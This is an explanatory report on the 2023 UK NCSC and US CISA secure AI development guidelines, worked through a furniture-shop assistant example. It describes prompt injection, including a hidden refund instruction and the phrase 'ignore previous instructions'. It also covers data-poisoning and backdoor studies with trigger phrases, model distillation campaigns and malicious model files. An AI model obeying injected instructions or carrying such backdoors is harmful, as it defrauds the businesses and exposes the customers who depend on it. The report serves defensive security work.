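# The 2023 Guidelines for Secure AI System Development by the UK NCSC and US CISA

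## What the guidelines are, who issued them and whom they hold responsible

The *Guidelines for secure AI system development* are a 20-page document of voluntary advice on protecting artificial intelligence (AI) systems against attack, theft and tampering. The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published them in November 2023 with 21 partner bodies. The 17 guidelines follow the four stages of an AI system's life: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. They are mainly for organisations that build AI systems or put them on the market, because the agencies want those organisations, rather than their customers, to be mainly responsible for security.

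The NCSC is the part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, that advises businesses, public bodies and citizens on cyber security. CISA is part of the US Department of Homeland Security and coordinates the protection of the country's critical infrastructure.

### Publication and setting

CISA announced the guidelines on Sunday 26 November 2023, and the NCSC launched them the next day at an event for 100 guests from industry and government. In its press release, *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, the NCSC described the work as UK-led, as did New Zealand's NCSC (2023). But Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said in CISA's press release that the two agencies had led it together.

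Governments produced several AI policies that autumn. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October. The G7 group of large industrial democracies had drawn up a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI under its Hiroshima Process. On 1 and 2 November the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments agreed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of "frontier" AI, meaning the most advanced models. *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, a post by Claire W on the NCSC's blog, presented the guidelines as a complement to all of these. They deal only with cyber security, a narrower subject than the declaration's, but they apply to every kind of machine learning and not just to frontier models.

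### The agencies and what their endorsement means

The document lists 21 partners besides the two lead agencies. Two are American, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI. The other 19 come from 16 countries. Seven of these are in Europe (France, Germany, Italy, Norway, Poland, Estonia and the Czech Republic) and five in the Asia-Pacific region (Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and New Zealand). The remaining four are Canada, Chile, Nigeria and Israel. Estonia, Japan and Poland each have two bodies on the list. With the lead agencies, that makes 23 bodies from 18 countries, including every G7 member.

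Other sources, some of them official, give different counts. The *Code of practice for the cyber security of AI*, from the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), says that 19 international partners endorsed the guidelines, which matches the list if the NSA and the FBI are left out. DSIT's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* refers to agencies from 18 countries. *AI Cybersecurity*, an article from AFCEA, an American association for military communications, has "22 Nations" in its headline, apparently from adding the United States to the 21 partner agencies and counting them all as countries. Even the NCSC's press release names only 20 of the 21 partners, omitting Poland's digital ministry.

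China is not on the list, although its government had signed the Bletchley Declaration less than four weeks before. Nigeria is the only African country and Chile the only Latin American one, so the NCSC's description of the guidelines as "global" is somewhat exaggerated. The group was still large for a document of this kind. By comparison, six agencies from five English-speaking countries published the May 2026 joint guidance on AI agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks), according to Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI* (2026).

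The agencies call joining a publication "co-sealing". The guidelines do not define the term, but in practice an agency that co-seals a document lets its name and emblem appear on it as one of the publishers, to tell organisations in its own country that the advice is sound. The agency need not have written the text. For example, eight more agencies co-sealed an earlier guide on software security when CISA updated it in October 2023, although other agencies had first published it in April.

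Co-sealing the guidelines commits an agency to very little. Satter and Bartz, in *US, Britain, other countries ink agreement to make AI 'secure by design'*, reported for Reuters that the agreement was non-binding. In the guidelines, no agency promises to propose a law, inspect a company or follow the advice in its own systems. The disclaimer at the front also rules out liability, as far as the law allows, for any loss from using the document. The only commitment came from the two lead agencies, which would review the guidelines regularly, according to Claire W.

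Each partner decided how to use the text. The NSA (2023) issued it as one of its own information sheets and recommended it for national security systems, the Defense Department and defence contractors. Japan's cyber security centre made a provisional translation and presented the guidelines as a supplement to the Hiroshima Process, according to SOFTIC, Japan's Software Information Center.

The copy of the guidelines on the FBI's website credits 17 outside contributors, of which 11 are companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir. The rest are university centres at Georgetown, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, and two research institutes, RAND and the Alan Turing Institute. Evidently more than one version of the acknowledgements went out. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's copy (2023) credits 16, omitting the AI company Inflection. Alexandra Brodie, a partner at the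 law firm Gowling WLG, counted 19, including Amazon, which appears in neither government copy. Silicon Republic, an Irish technology news site, also named Amazon.

No company co-sealed the guidelines. Computer Weekly reported that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had, but it confused co-sealing with contributing, which is a lesser role. Several of the firms that would have to implement the guidelines did contribute to the text, however, and the document does not show who proposed or resisted what.

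### What the guidelines cover

The agencies use "AI" to mean machine learning. They define this as software containing a model, a component that finds patterns in data without a person having programmed the rules and uses statistical reasoning to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. The definition covers spam filters and large language models (systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text), but not a tax program that applies rules its programmers wrote.

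The guidelines cover only security. The agencies place tests for safety and fairness out of scope, though they call cyber security a precondition for AI systems to be safe and fair.

The agencies define a "provider" as any person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A "user" supplies inputs and receives outputs. The agencies wrote primarily for providers who use a model that an organisation hosts, or who reach a model through an external application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The typical reader is therefore a company that builds a product on somebody else's model, and such companies far outnumber those that train large models. Some of the advice makes sense only for companies that train their own models, and the agencies accept that not every guideline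 will apply to every organisation. They also urge managers, data scientists and the people who sign off on risks to read the document.

### Why AI needs security guidance of its own

An attacker with a stolen password can break into an AI system just as they could any other software, and the NSA stressed that the guidelines do not replace ordinary security practice. The guidelines add advice on weaknesses that come from learning. Conventional software's behaviour follows from code that a programmer wrote and can correct, whereas a model's behaviour follows largely from its training data and, in a language model, from whatever text it receives. An attacker who controls some of that data or text can therefore change what the system does without touching the code.

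Adversarial machine learning is the general name for attacks that exploit such weaknesses. The agencies use the term for attacks on the hardware, software, workflows and supply chains of machine learning as well as on the model itself. They say these attacks can make the model's answers worse, let users do things they have no permission to do, or reveal sensitive information about the model.

To illustrate the attacks, suppose an online furniture shop uses an AI assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders, drafts replies and can issue refunds.

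- **Adversarial machine learning** in its classic form would be a customer altering a few pixels in a photograph of an intact table, so that the assistant classifies the table as broken.
- **Prompt injection** means placing text in a language model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. Here, a customer could hide a line in an email telling the assistant to approve a full refund.
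- **Data poisoning** means corrupting training data or user feedback so that the trained model misbehaves. If the assistant learns from ratings, a group of fraudsters could give top marks to every reply that grants a refund without proof of purchase.
- **Model extraction** means copying a model's abilities through its answers. A competitor could send the assistant many thousands of questions and train a cheaper imitation on the replies.

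The shop's staff could not easily spot any of these by looking at the product they bought, because they have no access to the training data and cannot tell how the model would react to emails it has not yet received.

### Who answers for security

The agencies' central rule is that the provider of an AI component should take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain. They argue that these users, both firms that build the component into their own products and final customers, usually lack the visibility or expertise to understand and address the risks. The provider should build in protections where it can and make the most secure option the default. If it cannot remove a risk, it should tell the users below it what risk they and their own users are accepting, and advise them on how to use the component securely.

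The rule comes from an existing doctrine for software in general. In April 2023 nine agencies, including CISA, the NSA and the FBI, called on technology manufacturers to make products "secure by design" and "secure by default". Secure by design means that the manufacturer builds security in from the start and takes responsibility for its customers' security, and that its leaders treat this as a business priority. Secure by default means that a product ships with its safest settings already on, so the furniture shop's assistant would arrive with refunds switched off. The agencies admit that secure by design takes significant resources throughout a system's life, but argue that it saves costly redesign later.

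In *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines*, the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine connected the guidelines' shift of responsibility from users to producers with the Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy, which also made that shift. Unlike the guidelines, the strategy called for legislation to stop software companies from disclaiming liability for vulnerabilities.

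Under this rule, a firm in a supply chain can be both a user and a provider. Suppose a model maker trains a language model and sells access to it through an API, an application builder uses the model to make the furniture shop's assistant, and the shop buys the assistant. The builder is then both the model maker's user and the shop's provider. The shop seems to be only a user. But if it had commissioned the assistant and offered it to shoppers under its own brand, it would also meet the agencies' definition of a provider and would owe its shoppers the same care.

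The model maker can train its model to resist instructions like the hidden line in the email. If some still get through, under the rule it should tell the builder and advise against letting the model move money unchecked. The builder can then cap refunds at the price of the order and require staff to approve large ones. Some risk will remain, perhaps of small fraudulent refunds, and the builder should explain this to the shop, which can decide whether to accept it or leave refunds switched off. The assistant also handles names and addresses, and the agencies want providers to treat AI security risks as critical wherever a compromise could leak confidential information.

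In the cases so far, the rule gives each task to the firm best able to do it, but it works less well when the danger comes from combining parts. The model maker may not know that the builder has connected its model to a payment system, so it can give only general warnings. The builder knows about the payments but cannot inspect the training data for poisoning. The agencies ask the builder to examine the model maker's security before relying on it, yet they acknowledge that builders often cannot see enough to judge, and the guidelines give them no right to demand more. Each warning also has to pass through every firm in the chain, so if one firm fails to pass it on, everyone further down goes without it.

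The agencies acknowledge that their two-party account is too simple. They say the arrangement is "increasingly uncommon" and that complex supply chains make it harder for end users to see who is responsible. They do not say how two providers should divide a risk that neither controls alone. They also do not say who pays when an attack succeeds, which depends on the firms' contracts and on other law.

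The 17 guidelines apply the rule stage by stage. Each has a heading and a few paragraphs that describe, in the present tense, a provider who already does what the agencies recommend (for example, "You treat logs as sensitive data").

| Stage | Number | Guidelines, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 4 | Raise staff awareness of threats and risks; Model the threats to your system; Design your system for security as well as functionality and performance; Consider security benefits and trade-offs when selecting your AI model |
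| Secure development | 4 | Secure your supply chain; Identify, track and protect your assets; Document your data, models and prompts; Manage your technical debt |
| Secure deployment | 5 | Secure your infrastructure; Protect your model continuously; Develop incident management procedures; Release AI responsibly; Make it easy for users to do the right things |
| Secure operation and maintenance | 4 | Monitor your system's behaviour; Monitor your system's inputs; Follow a secure by design approach to updates; Collect and share lessons learned |

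## Designing and building a system to the guidelines

The first eight guidelines cover the work a provider does before an AI system goes live. Suppose the furniture shop builds its own assistant instead of buying one, which makes it a provider as well as a user. The assistant calls an outside company's language model through an API and has two tools, one that looks up order records and one that issues refunds. It handles 40,000 queries a month.

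### Training and threat modelling

In the first guideline, on staff awareness, NCSC and CISA want senior leaders to understand the threats to AI systems, developers to learn secure coding, and users to receive guidance on the risks. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which DSIT commissioned, recommends fitting the training to each role. At the retailer, developers might practise attacking a test copy of the assistant, while the finance manager learns that some fraudulent refunds will get through. A log of who attended, when, and with which version of the material would show that the training took place, but not that it worked. The training has failed if a support worker sees a strange conversation about refunds and does not know whom to tell.

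The second guideline is to write a threat model, an account of who might attack a system, how, and with what effect. The agencies want providers to consider harm to users and wider society as well as to themselves, and to document their decisions.

| Threat | Effect | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A customer hides instructions in a message to get a refund they are not owed | The retailer loses money, and loses more if the trick spreads online | Ordinary code outside the model checks each refund against the order and limits the size and number of refunds |
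| A customer persuades the assistant to reveal somebody else's order | Names, addresses and purchases leak | The lookup tool returns only the signed-in customer's orders, whatever the model requests |
| A developer downloads a malicious component, such as a small model for sorting messages | An attacker gets into the retailer's computers and steals passwords | Developers use approved sources and safe file formats, and first load any new model on an isolated machine |

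Sotiropoulos recommends recording how likely and how severe each threat is. The retailer would probably rate the first threat the most likely, since any customer can try it, and the third the most severe. Sotiropoulos also advises including functions the provider does not use. For example, if the model accepts images, an attacker could send one even though the retailer only wants text.

A threat model goes out of date whenever the system changes. If it was last updated before the newest tool was added, or if an incident matches none of its entries, the retailer has neglected it.

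### Deciding whether to use AI, and whose

The third guideline, on designing for security as well as functionality and performance, is the longest. It begins with whether AI is the best way to do the task. Suppose 16,000 of the retailer's 40,000 monthly queries are about where a parcel is. An ordinary tracking page can answer those more cheaply, and nobody can make it do something else by typing instructions. The other 24,000 are complaints and questions in the customer's own words, which suit a language model better. Ordinary code should still determine whether a customer is owed a refund, because that depends mostly on dates and prices.

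The retailer must then choose between training a model, adapting an existing one and calling an API. If it trained its own, it would know what was in the training data and could keep customers' messages in-house. But it would need a lot of expertise and computing power, and would have to protect both the data and the finished model.

Fine-tuning an existing model (training it further) on past conversations is quicker and could teach it about the retailer's products. However, Sotiropoulos warns that this may mean sharing sensitive data with the model's maker.

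Calling an API takes the least work, and the maker maintains the model. But customers' messages leave the retailer's control, and the retailer cannot inspect the model or its training data. NCSC and CISA recommend controls on what is sent to an outside service, such as making users log in and confirm before they send sensitive information.

The retailer chooses the API because its queries are fairly ordinary, and removes payment details from messages before sending them. A short note recording the decision, the rejected options and the reasons is enough. If there is no note, the retailer may have assumed from the start that it needed a language model.

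### Why checking inputs is not enough

The agencies also tell providers to check and sanitise inputs, which means removing or neutralising anything harmful in them. This works well against many older attacks but much less well against prompt injection.

David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post that the NCSC published in December 2025. SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection attack, somebody types SQL into a web form, and a badly written program pastes it into its own query, so the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's text so that the database never treats the text as a command.

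Language models do not separate instructions from data. The developer's instructions and the customer's email reach the model as one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), and the model predicts the next token from all of them. If the email contains an instruction, nothing in the model's design marks it as data. David C therefore argues that prompt injection may never be preventable in the way SQL injection is.

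A filter could block the phrase "ignore previous instructions", but an attacker can reword the request in endless ways. Developers can also mark which text is data, or train the model to prioritize the developer's instructions. David C considers these measures useful for making attacks harder, but warns against any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, similarly doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They point out that researchers have failed for over a decade to solve the related problem of altered images that fool image classifiers.

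### Limiting what the assistant can do

If the retailer cannot be sure of keeping malicious instructions out, it has to limit the damage they can do. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because an attacker can trick it into using powers that the attacker lacks. The designer should assume that an attacker can use every tool the model can reach. David C says the task may not suit a language model if the remaining risk is too great.

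The 2023 guidelines already contained the main remedies. NCSC and CISA told providers to restrict the actions that AI components can trigger and to apply least privilege, which means giving each person or component only the access its task needs. They listed these measures alongside input checks without ranking them, whereas David C puts the limits on actions first. David C also repeats a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. While reading a customer's email, the retailer's assistant should therefore be able to do only what that customer could do on the website.

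Suppose the refund tool rejects any refund above £50 and stops after 200 refunds a day. Even an attacker with complete control of the model can then take at most 200 × £50 = £10,000 a day. The limits must be in the tool's own code. If they are only in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, an attacker can try to override them like any other text.

A loss of £10,000 a day would still come to £300,000 over 30 days if nobody noticed. The retailer can reduce the loss by setting the limits closer to genuine demand. If honest customers need about 60 small refunds a day, a limit of 80 would cut the maximum daily loss to £4,000. But an attacker could use up the limit and leave honest customers without refunds, so the tool should pass further requests to staff instead of rejecting them. The limits don't protect personal data, so the lookup tool needs its own restriction.

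Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a stricter principle. Once a model has read untrusted text, that text should not be able to trigger any harmful action. For a customer-service chatbot, they suggest restricting the model to a fixed list of harmless actions, such as sending the customer a link to their last order. The retailer could follow this principle by letting the assistant open a refund request but not approve it. This would sacrifice some of the convenience of instant refunds, so with the £50 cap the retailer compromises by accepting a known maximum loss.

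Human approval also has limits. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that tired or overloaded reviewers approve unsafe actions, so the retailer should reserve human approval for large or unusual refunds.

The agencies say little about how to arrange the parts of such a system, and other official bodies also said little at first. In *Designing Secure AI-based Systems*, Schneider, Saha and colleagues (2024) examined 42 documents from bodies including the NCSC and found no guidance on architecture in any of them. They collected 16 recommendations from academic papers, including a switch that changes a system from acting automatically to making suggestions for a person to review. With this switch, the retailer could stop automatic refunds during an attack while the assistant kept answering questions.

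To show that it has followed this part of the guideline, the retailer should record the assistant's tools, their permissions and limits, and the results of tests in which developers tried to exceed them. If the assistant issued a £70 refund, that would mean the cap had failed. A less obvious failure is a permission that no task needs, such as permission to change a delivery address when the assistant only answers questions about deliveries.

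### Choosing a model

The fourth guideline concerns the choice of model. A large model can handle more varied requests but is harder to interpret. NCSC and CISA say a simpler, more transparent model may be better where a provider has to explain, debug or audit the results. They also advise providers to consider the quality and origin of the training data, and whether to harden the model, for example by training it on examples of attacks.

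Sotiropoulos gives the example of a company that must explain its fraud-detection decisions. It could use gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, instead of a deep neural network. The retailer can use a large language model to write the replies and a small decision-tree model to flag suspicious refund requests, so that staff can see which facts led to each flag. The retailer should also block images and speech if the assistant needs only text.

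The organisation should keep the results of testing each candidate model on the same sample of past queries, the reasons for its choice, and a date for reviewing it. The model was probably a poor choice if staff cannot tell a customer why the system delayed a refund.

### Suppliers and model files

Development begins with the supply chain. The agencies want providers to hold AI suppliers to the standards they apply to other software, and to have an alternative ready for any critical system. The retailer should ask the model's maker how it tests for prompt injection, how long it keeps customers' messages and how it announces changes to the model. It also needs a fallback, perhaps a second API or a web form that staff answer.

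Although the retailer uses an API, its developers may also download smaller models, such as one that sorts messages by topic. In their third guideline, the agencies tell providers to treat such models as untrusted third-party code, because loading one can run an attacker's program.

Many models come in pickle, a format for saving objects in the programming language Python. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, which can include calling a function named in the file. That function might rebuild a table of numbers, but an attacker can instead name one that runs commands on the computer. The commands run as soon as somebody loads the model, before anyone uses it.

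*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes a malicious file uploaded on 27 March 2026 to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The file looked like a version of Qwen2, a language model from China. It should have been about 300 megabytes, but it was 10.2 kilobytes. It contained a command that connected the victim's computer to an attacker's server and let the attacker control the computer by typing commands. Hugging Face's scanners missed it, and the model was downloaded 108 times in three days.

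Ali and Case built a tool that runs models and watches what they do. It found 41 malicious models among 105,000 on Hugging Face, and four existing scanners each detected between 29% and 93% of those. This comparison favours the new tool because it covers only the models that tool had caught. In a separate check of 10,000 models, the tool found five of the eight that people confirmed as malicious. Scanning is therefore useful but unreliable, and the agencies are right to ask for isolation as well. The retailer should first load a new model on a machine that stores no passwords and cannot reach the internet or the company's network. The retailer should also prefer formats such as SafeTensors, which store only the model's numbers and cannot run code.

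A model in a safe file format can still come with malicious code in another file. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake copy of an OpenAI model. Its makers copied the real model's description almost word for word, and the page showed more than 200,000 downloads. A separate script for loading the model installed a program that steals information from Windows computers. Developers should check who published a model rather than trust its popularity or description.

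The retailer can record all this in a list of approved components, with the source and version of each and the person who checked it. If a running component is not on the list, somebody has bypassed the check.

### Assets and documentation

Under the sixth guideline, providers should identify, track and protect their assets. NCSC and CISA count models, data, prompts, user feedback, logs and assessments of a model's weaknesses as assets. Logs are easy to overlook, but at 40,000 queries a month, the retailer would log 480,000 in a year, many with names, addresses and complaints. An attacker who stole the logs might learn more than one who stole the system prompt. The agencies therefore want providers to treat logs as sensitive data. They also want providers to be able to restore every asset to a known good state after an attack.

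A register should list each asset's location, owner and sensitivity, and who has access to it. The retailer should also practise restoring the system from its backups. If it cannot restore the system, or if an old copy of the logs turns up on a developer's laptop, the register is inadequate.

The seventh guideline is for providers to document how they made and run their models, datasets and system prompts. The agencies ask for the sources of training data, the intended uses and limits, likely failures, and cryptographic hashes or signatures for detecting altered files. Sotiropoulos recommends version control for system prompts, so that developers can see every change. If the assistant suddenly started approving refunds for used mattresses, the retailer could check the dated history to see whether somebody had just changed the prompt.

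### Data poisoning and records of sources

Records of data sources matter because an attacker may need to corrupt only a tiny part of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each containing some normal text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They aimed to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only the trigger sets off, so that the model would produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

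The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, so the poisoned text made up 0.00016% of its training data, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. The number of poisoned documents therefore mattered much more than their share of the total. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests after a trigger.

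Souly and colleagues did not test models above 13 billion parameters, and producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than, say, sending money to an attacker. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

Two studies from 2026 addressed that last question, with different results. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters and then turned them into agents using clean data. They poisoned 0.1% of the original training text, about 100 million tokens, compared with roughly 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents. When a certain company's name appeared in a file path, the largest model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test prompts. The smallest model did so for only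 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, even the largest model did so for only 10.5%.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), by contrast, larger models kept less of the poison's effect after later training, with the smallest keeping about 40% and the two largest under 15%. The poison in that study was meant to shift the models' preferences and did not use a trigger, which may explain the difference. It is therefore still unclear how the risk changes with model size after all training is finished.

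A large dataset does not make a few bad documents harmless. Anyone can write to the retailer's customer services, and 250 messages would be only 0.6% of a month's queries. The number needed to poison a model fine-tuned on those messages might be higher or lower, since Souly and colleagues used much longer documents and had a different aim. If the retailer fine-tunes a model on past conversations, it should record which account each came from and when, so that it can find and remove a suspicious group. As long as the retailer only calls an API, it can only ask the model's maker what records the maker keeps.

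### Technical debt

Under the eighth guideline, providers should manage their technical debt, the future cost of engineering shortcuts that bring quick results but fall short of good practice. NCSC and CISA say that technical debt, like financial debt, is not always bad. They expect AI systems to have a lot of it, because developers work quickly and the field has few settled protocols and interfaces. Schneider and colleagues also found reports that AI code is often badly structured, with a great deal of extra code to make incompatible parts work together.

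Suppose that, to meet a launch date, the retailer's developers put the £50 refund limit in the system prompt and plan to move it into the refund tool later. The assistant may work well in ordinary use, so nobody has a pressing reason to finish the work. The retailer should record the shortcut in a register, with the risk, the person responsible and a date for fixing it. This shortcut should be fixed before the launch, because a limit in the prompt gives no real protection against prompt injection. Technical debt is becoming unmanageable if the same entries stay in the register for months, or if developers are afraid to change the prompt because they don't know what depends on it.

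The agencies want plans for retiring AI systems. For example, when a retailer replaces an AI assistant, it should cancel the old assistant's access to orders and refunds, do the same for any test versions, and decide which logs to delete. Otherwise an attacker might find a forgotten test version that can still issue refunds.

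## Releasing, running and updating the system

The other nine guidelines cover the retailer's assistant from launch onwards. In April 2024, the NSA, CISA and five other agencies added advice on running AI systems that somebody else developed, which CISA announced in *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024).

### Separating the live system from the rest

The first deployment guideline is to secure the infrastructure. NCSC and CISA want providers to control access to their APIs, models and data during research as well as after launch, and to keep environments that hold sensitive code or data separate from other environments.

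The retailer can run one copy of the assistant for development, one for testing and one for customers. The first two hold invented orders, and their refund tool moves no money. Each copy has its own passwords and keys, so a thief who steals a developer's laptop can reach only invented customer records. A manager should keep a list of the people and programs with access to each copy and review it every few months. To check the separation, a developer can try a test key on the live refund tool, which should reject it. Developers can also weaken the separation by copying real conversations into the test system to make the tests more realistic.

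### Two ways to steal a model

The second deployment guideline is to protect the model continuously. An attacker can steal a model directly by copying its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The attacker can then run the model and study it for weaknesses without anyone noticing. The defence is ordinary security, such as restricting who can read the weights file and watching for large transfers.

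The retailer holds the small model that flags suspicious refund requests, while the weights of the large language model stay with its maker. A fraudster who copied the small model could try out requests on it until one passed.

An attacker can also copy a model indirectly, without breaking in, by opening accounts, asking the model questions and training another model on the answers. This attack is called model extraction. Developers call the training method distillation, and it is also a normal way for a company to make a smaller, cheaper version of its own model.

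In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of extracting the abilities of its model Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

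The accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each, so a limit on each account might not have stopped the campaigns. Anthropic instead looked for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and thousands of variations on one prompt.

Anthropic identified the companies mainly from its own records. It also had a commercial interest in the accusation and used it to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. The US government supported the accusation in September 2026, when the NSA, CISA and FBI named the same three companies and three others in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It is less clear what to call the conduct, and Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic objected to the false accounts and broken terms of service, not to distillation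 itself.

The problem continued after detection. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to another Chinese company, Alibaba. That is about nine times Anthropic's February total for all three companies.

A furniture shop's assistant is a much less valuable target. The retailer can make customers log in, limit their queries, and set an alarm for when many accounts send similar queries. It should record those alarms and how staff responded. If a competitor's assistant starts using the retailer's odd turns of phrase, the controls have probably failed.

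Attackers can sometimes also reconstruct a model's training data by querying it. NCSC and CISA mention differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data affects the model by adding measured noise during training, but warn that such guarantees can be difficult or expensive to provide. If the retailer ever fine-tunes a model on past conversations, removing names and addresses first would be simpler.

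### Checking a model file

Attackers may tamper with a model instead of stealing it, so the agencies want providers to publish a cryptographic hash or signature for each model file and dataset as soon as training ends. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash.

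Suppose the retailer downloads a new model for sorting messages. The publisher has run SHA-256 on the original file and posted the resulting hash on its website. A developer runs SHA-256 on the downloaded copy and compares the two hashes. If they match, the copy is identical to the file the publisher hashed. If they differ, the developer should delete the file without loading it. The retailer can store the hash in its list of approved components and repeat the check whenever the assistant restarts.

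An attacker who controls the publisher's website could replace both the file and the hash. A digital signature is safer, because the publisher makes it with a secret key and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The attacker would have to steal the secret key as well, which is why the agencies stress good key management. Neither method shows that a model is harmless, because the publisher may have hashed and signed a model whose training data somebody had poisoned.

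The retailer can't run this check on the large language model because it never receives the file. It has to trust the maker to run the advertised version.

### Preparing for incidents

The agencies treat security incidents as inevitable and want providers to plan for different kinds. The retailer's plan might cover a wave of fraudulent refunds, a leak of customers' addresses, and a security breach at the company that makes the model. For each incident, the plan should name the person who can switch off the refund tool at night. With the refund limits in place, an attack that went unnoticed for a weekend could cost £20,000.

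The retailer should keep offline backups of its prompts, code and model files, since an attacker inside the network may be able to delete or encrypt any backup connected to it. It should also practise its incident response plan and record how long each step takes. More than one person should know how to stop refunds, in case one of them is on holiday.

The agencies also tell providers to give customers good audit logs at no extra charge. Otherwise a customer may not realize it needs the logs until after an attack, when it is too late to start recording. As the model maker's customer, the retailer could compare the maker's log of requests with its own. Requests that the retailer never sent would suggest that someone had stolen its key.

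### Testing before release

Under the fourth deployment guideline, providers should release a system only after security evaluation, including red teaming, in which testers attack the system to find weaknesses before real attackers do. The retailer's testers could hide instructions in emails, ask for other customers' orders, and try to get refunds above £50.

If testers try 300 typical attacks and all fail, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1 in 100 such attacks would succeed (3 ÷ 300, by the rule of three). Real attackers could succeed more often because they will choose their best attempts and learn from failures.

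The test report should list each attack, its result, any fix, and the person who accepted the remaining risk. A report that arrives too late to delay the launch is a bad sign. The agencies also want providers to tell users about known limitations, so the retailer should warn customers that the assistant can get the returns policy wrong.

### Making the safe setting the easy one

The agencies say the most secure setting should ideally be the only one. Where users need a choice, the default should protect them against common threats. The retailer never needs the lookup tool to show one customer another's orders, so there should be no setting that allows it. Managers may need to change the refund limit during a product recall, so the limit can be adjustable, with a low default and a second person's approval for any increase.

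A register of settings should give the business reason for each setting and the risk it creates. If staff keep turning off a protection to get their work done, the retailer should redesign it. Customers also need to know what they are responsible for, such as keeping their password secret, and whether employees read their messages or the retailer uses those messages for training.

### Watching for sudden and gradual change

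The first guideline for operating the system is to monitor its behaviour. A sudden change is easy to see. If the assistant normally issues about 60 refunds a day and issues 200 one morning, somebody should investigate at once.

Gradual change is harder to notice. Suppose the assistant approves 40% of refund requests at launch, and the figure rises by half a percentage point a week. No single week looks unusual, but after 20 weeks the figure is 50%. The retailer should compare each week with the launch period as well as with the week before. The cause may be an attack, a change to the model, or what the agencies call natural data drift, such as a rise in valid refund requests after a batch of badly made chairs. A weekly chart with a note explaining each unusual movement would show that the retailer is monitoring the system.

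### Logging and screening inputs

The next guideline is to monitor inputs, within privacy and data protection law. The agencies want providers to log queries to help them investigate an attack and repair the damage. The retailer could remove payment details, restrict access to the logs, and delete them after a fixed period. It should record why it chose that period, because keeping logs longer exposes more personal data and deleting them too soon may destroy evidence. The logs should be detailed enough for staff to find out what the assistant had read before it issued a fraudulent refund.

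The agencies also suggest detecting adversarial inputs automatically. Suppose 20 of the retailer's 40,000 monthly queries are attacks, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of ordinary queries.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Ordinary queries | about 400 | about 39,580 | 39,980 |
| All queries | about 418 | about 39,582 | 40,000 |

Only 18 of the 418 alarms, or about 4%, are real. The detector mistakenly flags just 1% of ordinary queries, but there are so many ordinary queries that the false alarms far outnumber the real ones.

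If each alarm takes five minutes to check, staff will spend about 35 hours a month on them and find one attack for every 23 alarms. They may start dismissing alarms without reading them properly. A detector that caught 99% of attacks would barely help, because only about 5% of alarms would be real. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would help much more, because it would leave about 40 false alarms and 31% of alarms would be real.

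The retailer could block every suspicious query automatically, but that would turn away about 400 honest queries a month. It would do better to let the assistant keep answering and have staff handle any refunds in those conversations.

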